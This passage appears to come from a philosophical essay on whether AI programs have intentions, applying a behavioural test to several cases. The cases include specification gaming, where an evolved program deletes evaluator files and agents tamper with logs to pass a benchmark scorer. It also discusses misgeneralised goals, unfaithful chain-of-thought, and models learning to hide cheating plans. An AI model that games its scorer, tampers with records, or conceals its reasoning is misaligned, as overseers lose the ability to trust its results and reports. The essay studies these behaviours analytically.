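We made up the coding agent's preferences, but we usually have to infer a real program's preferences from its behaviour. Ward and colleagues propose fixing an outcome so that the program's actions can't affect it, then checking whether the program acts differently. They prove that this test agrees with their original definition if the program always makes the best possible choice, however we change its circumstances, and only changes its behaviour when it gains by doing so.

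A calculator asked for 17 × 23 will work it out even if we have already written 391 on paper beside it, so it doesn't intend to tell us the answer. But a thermostat doesn't switch on the heating if a fire is already keeping the room warm, so by the behavioural test it intends the room to be warm.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition may apply to a very broad range of systems. They reply that it becomes more appropriate the better we can model the system as a rational agent. That is sensible, but it makes intention a matter of degree and brings back Dennett's question of when such a model is worth using. Someone who already thinks that thermostats have no intentions will treat the test as a way of detecting goal-directed behaviour, which would be evidence of intention only in systems that also have whatever thermostats lack. People who accept the agency condition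 usually think that what thermostats lack is consciousness.

### Can anyone intend to have an idea?

Suppose somebody had sent GPT-5.4 Pro the same problem that Price sent, along with a correct proof. The model would probably have checked or explained that proof instead of looking for another. If so, by the behavioural test, it intended Price to end up with a proof.

The program can't have intended to come up with the new connection that made its proof work, just as Lenat couldn't have aimed at a fleet he hadn't thought of. Intentions explain why people look for ideas and what they do with the ones they find, but not why they found one idea instead of another.

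Finding a solution is poor evidence that anything intended it. A long proof that works is unlikely to be an accident, so it suggests that some process selected good steps and rejected bad ones. But that process may be a search that keeps whatever scores well, and we can't tell from the proof alone whether it was.

Credit for a discovery probably doesn't always require an intention to make it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner set the praise for any unintended outcome at zero. That works for most good deeds, since we don't praise someone for dropping a wallet that a hungry person finds. It works less well for discoveries. Penzias and Wilson didn't intend to find radiation left over from the Big Bang. We could praise them for finding the cause of the hiss in their antenna, which they did intend to do, but most of the value of their discovery lay in something they weren't looking for.

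### The end is ours, but the means are not

Specification gaming can look more deliberate than other discoveries because it looks like cheating. Researchers noticed it long before AlphaEvolve found loopholes in its evaluators. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Joel Lehman and his colleagues asked people who work with evolutionary programs, like the one that designed NASA's antenna, for their best stories. The paper treats evolution as creative at least in the sense that we would call its solutions creative if a person had produced them. In some of the stories, evolution surprised the researchers by exposing bugs in their own code. Because the researchers chose which stories to send in, the collection shows that such things happen but not how often.

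In one well-known case, researchers were evolving programs to repair faulty software. They scored each candidate by comparing its output with the correct output, which they had stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, so the evaluator had nothing to compare the output with and gave perfect scores.

A human programmer who did this would be cheating. But the candidate contained an instruction to delete the files because of a random change, and it survived because that change raised its score. It would have deleted the files even if a perfect score had been guaranteed anyway, so by the behavioural test it intended nothing.

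The evolutionary program as a whole is a better subject for the test. If every candidate had received a perfect score from the start, the program would not have favoured one that deleted files. So it was directed towards the goal of a high score. But it had no information about what the files were for, and it couldn't have considered deleting them before a candidate happened to do so.

A more recent case involved agents that could plan. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Within four hours they had developed a "universal cheat", according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats, for example by tampering with logs.

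The tampering here seems to have been a means, like the deletion in the second version of our example, rather than a side effect, like the missing log in the first. We could check by giving the agents a scorer that accepts whatever they submit. If they then left the logs alone, they had been tampering with them to get their cheats accepted. Without such an experiment, an investigator has to infer the purpose from the records. In their full report for METR, which evaluates AI systems, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had to infer what the agents were after in the wider incident, when they also attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

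In all these cases, people set the goal and the program found a way to reach it. The researchers wanted working software, or an honest measure of the agents' skill, but they hadn't managed to express that in the objective. They asked for high scores and got them. So deleting the files wasn't their idea, for the same reason that the shape of NASA's antenna wasn't its engineers' idea.

A solution that cheats is no more evidence of intention than an honest one, because a search can find a loophole without any information about what counts as cheating. Cheating seems more deliberate to us because people rarely cheat by accident.

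### Goals that nobody specified

Sometimes the goal isn't the programmer's either. In the video game CoinRun, a character has to avoid enemies and obstacles and collect a coin. In the standard version, the character starts at the left of each level and the coin is always at the far right. An agent trained on these levels learned to collect the coin reliably. Lauro Langosco di Langosco and his colleagues then moved the coin, and the agent ran past it to the end of the level.

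The programmers rewarded the agent for collecting the coin, which was what they wanted it to do. But in training, an agent that tried to reach the end of the level would earn the same reward as one that tried to get the coin.

Ward and colleagues use this case to illustrate their behavioural test. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, which nearly guaranteed that it would get the coin, it still went to the end of the level. So getting the coin was not its reason for going there. An agent trained on levels with coins in many different places no longer headed for the end once it had an easy coin, so by this test it had intended to get the coin.

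Ward and colleagues conclude only that the coin wasn't by itself a sufficient reason for what the first agent did. A full test would also have to check whether the agent wanted the coin in combination with something else, which isn't practical.

The agent may just have had a habit of going right, rather than a goal of reaching the end of the level. We could test this by starting it near the right-hand end of a level that finishes on the left. An agent with the goal might turn around if it could see where the level finished, while one with only the habit would run into the wall. A habit that gets past enemies and obstacles is still impressive, but it is not an intention to reach the end.

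If the agent did have a goal, the programmers caused it by choosing levels in which the coin was always on the right, but they didn't choose the goal or know about it. This matters to the argument that a program's achievements belong to its programmer because the programmer made the program for a purpose. In specification gaming, the program at least pursues the objective that somebody wrote down. If the CoinRun agent had invented a clever way to reach the end of a level without the coin, the programmers couldn't claim to have supplied either the method or the purpose.

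The programmers could still have prevented this by varying the position of the coin, which was enough to produce an agent with a different goal. Programmers can therefore influence a program's goals without being able to write them down. Knowing what to vary is much harder when training a language model on thousands of kinds of task. After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for investigations into whether particular training runs had reinforced the agents' misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An answer would help the developer fix the problem and show whether the agents had been pursuing an objective that somebody gave them or one that they had picked up during training.

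### Trying the test on a language model

Ward and colleagues also tried their test on GPT-4. In one trial, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for medical help immediately and not to treat himself. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, provided he wasn't allergic. By the behavioural test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get him medical help.

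In another trial, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It gave hints about a long yellow fruit and stopped once the user had said the word. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting. The researchers then told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey", and once that succeeded, it moved on to "banana".

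The last trial went wrong. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive into English, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive, and named the explosive, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions to teach him how to make explosives, since it refused once he said he already knew.

Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have recognised their purpose all along, and the extra sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful.

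This is a general difficulty with testing language models. We can move a coin in a game without saying anything to the agent, but we usually fix an outcome for a chatbot by telling it about the outcome, and our wording may change its behaviour for some other reason. A better test would say the same thing in several ways and include control sentences that mention the explosive without guaranteeing anything. It would also repeat each prompt many times, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

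*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) sets out a more systematic approach. Researchers often measure goal-directedness by comparing an agent's actions with the best possible ones for a given goal. This comparison doesn't show whether an agent fell short because it has a different goal or because it isn't very good at the task. A beginner at chess wants to win as much as a grandmaster does, but plays worse moves. The evaluation therefore starts with ordinary tests of ability. It then makes controlled changes to the agent's surroundings and gives the agent tasks with several goals, some of which are only steps toward others.

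The evaluation also uses probes, simple programs for reading a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. If a probe can predict the agent's destination from that activity before the agent sets off, that is some evidence that the network represents a destination. This evidence would help distinguish Ruth from Sally, whom Dennett's stance treats alike. But information can be present in a network without affecting what it does. To show that the network uses the information, researchers would have to alter that information and see whether the agent goes somewhere else.

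### Should we believe what a model writes about its reasons?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, which may give us evidence of what they intend. In the "monkey" trial, GPT-4 wrote that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first, and then did so. The reasoning and the behaviour support each other as evidence of intent, although the researchers had told GPT-4 both to pursue the goal and to write down its reasoning.

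People can be wrong about their own reasons. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the right, but they explained their choices by the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position.

We can run a similar test on a language model by slipping a hint about the answer into a question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint but doesn't mention the hint in its reasoning, its stated reasoning omits something that affected the answer. When researchers at Anthropic ran such tests in 2025, the models usually didn't mention the hint.

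Written reasoning can still be evidence. Some problems are too hard for a model to solve without writing down the intermediate steps, so those steps are part of how it gets the answer. An explanation is weaker evidence if the model added it afterwards or could have reached the answer without it.

Suppose the coding agent writes, "I'll delete the log so that nobody notices." We could replace that sentence with a harmless one and let the agent continue from there. If it now leaves the log alone, the sentence helped cause the deletion. If it still deletes the log, something else may have caused the deletion, or the agent may have worked out the same plan again without writing it down. We could then make sure that nobody would ever read the log, and see whether the agent still deleted it.

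Developers can also spoil this evidence. If they penalise a model in training for writing down plans to cheat, it may learn to cheat without writing them down. So reasoning that shows no plan to cheat is more reassuring when nobody has trained the model to leave such plans out.

Even if the sentence about the log did cause the deletion, that would show only that the agent acted in order to hide something, not that it was conscious of doing so. Language models learn to write from people, who describe their intentions all the time and are usually conscious when they do. We would therefore expect a model to write "I want to hide this" in the right circumstances whether or not it was aware of wanting anything.
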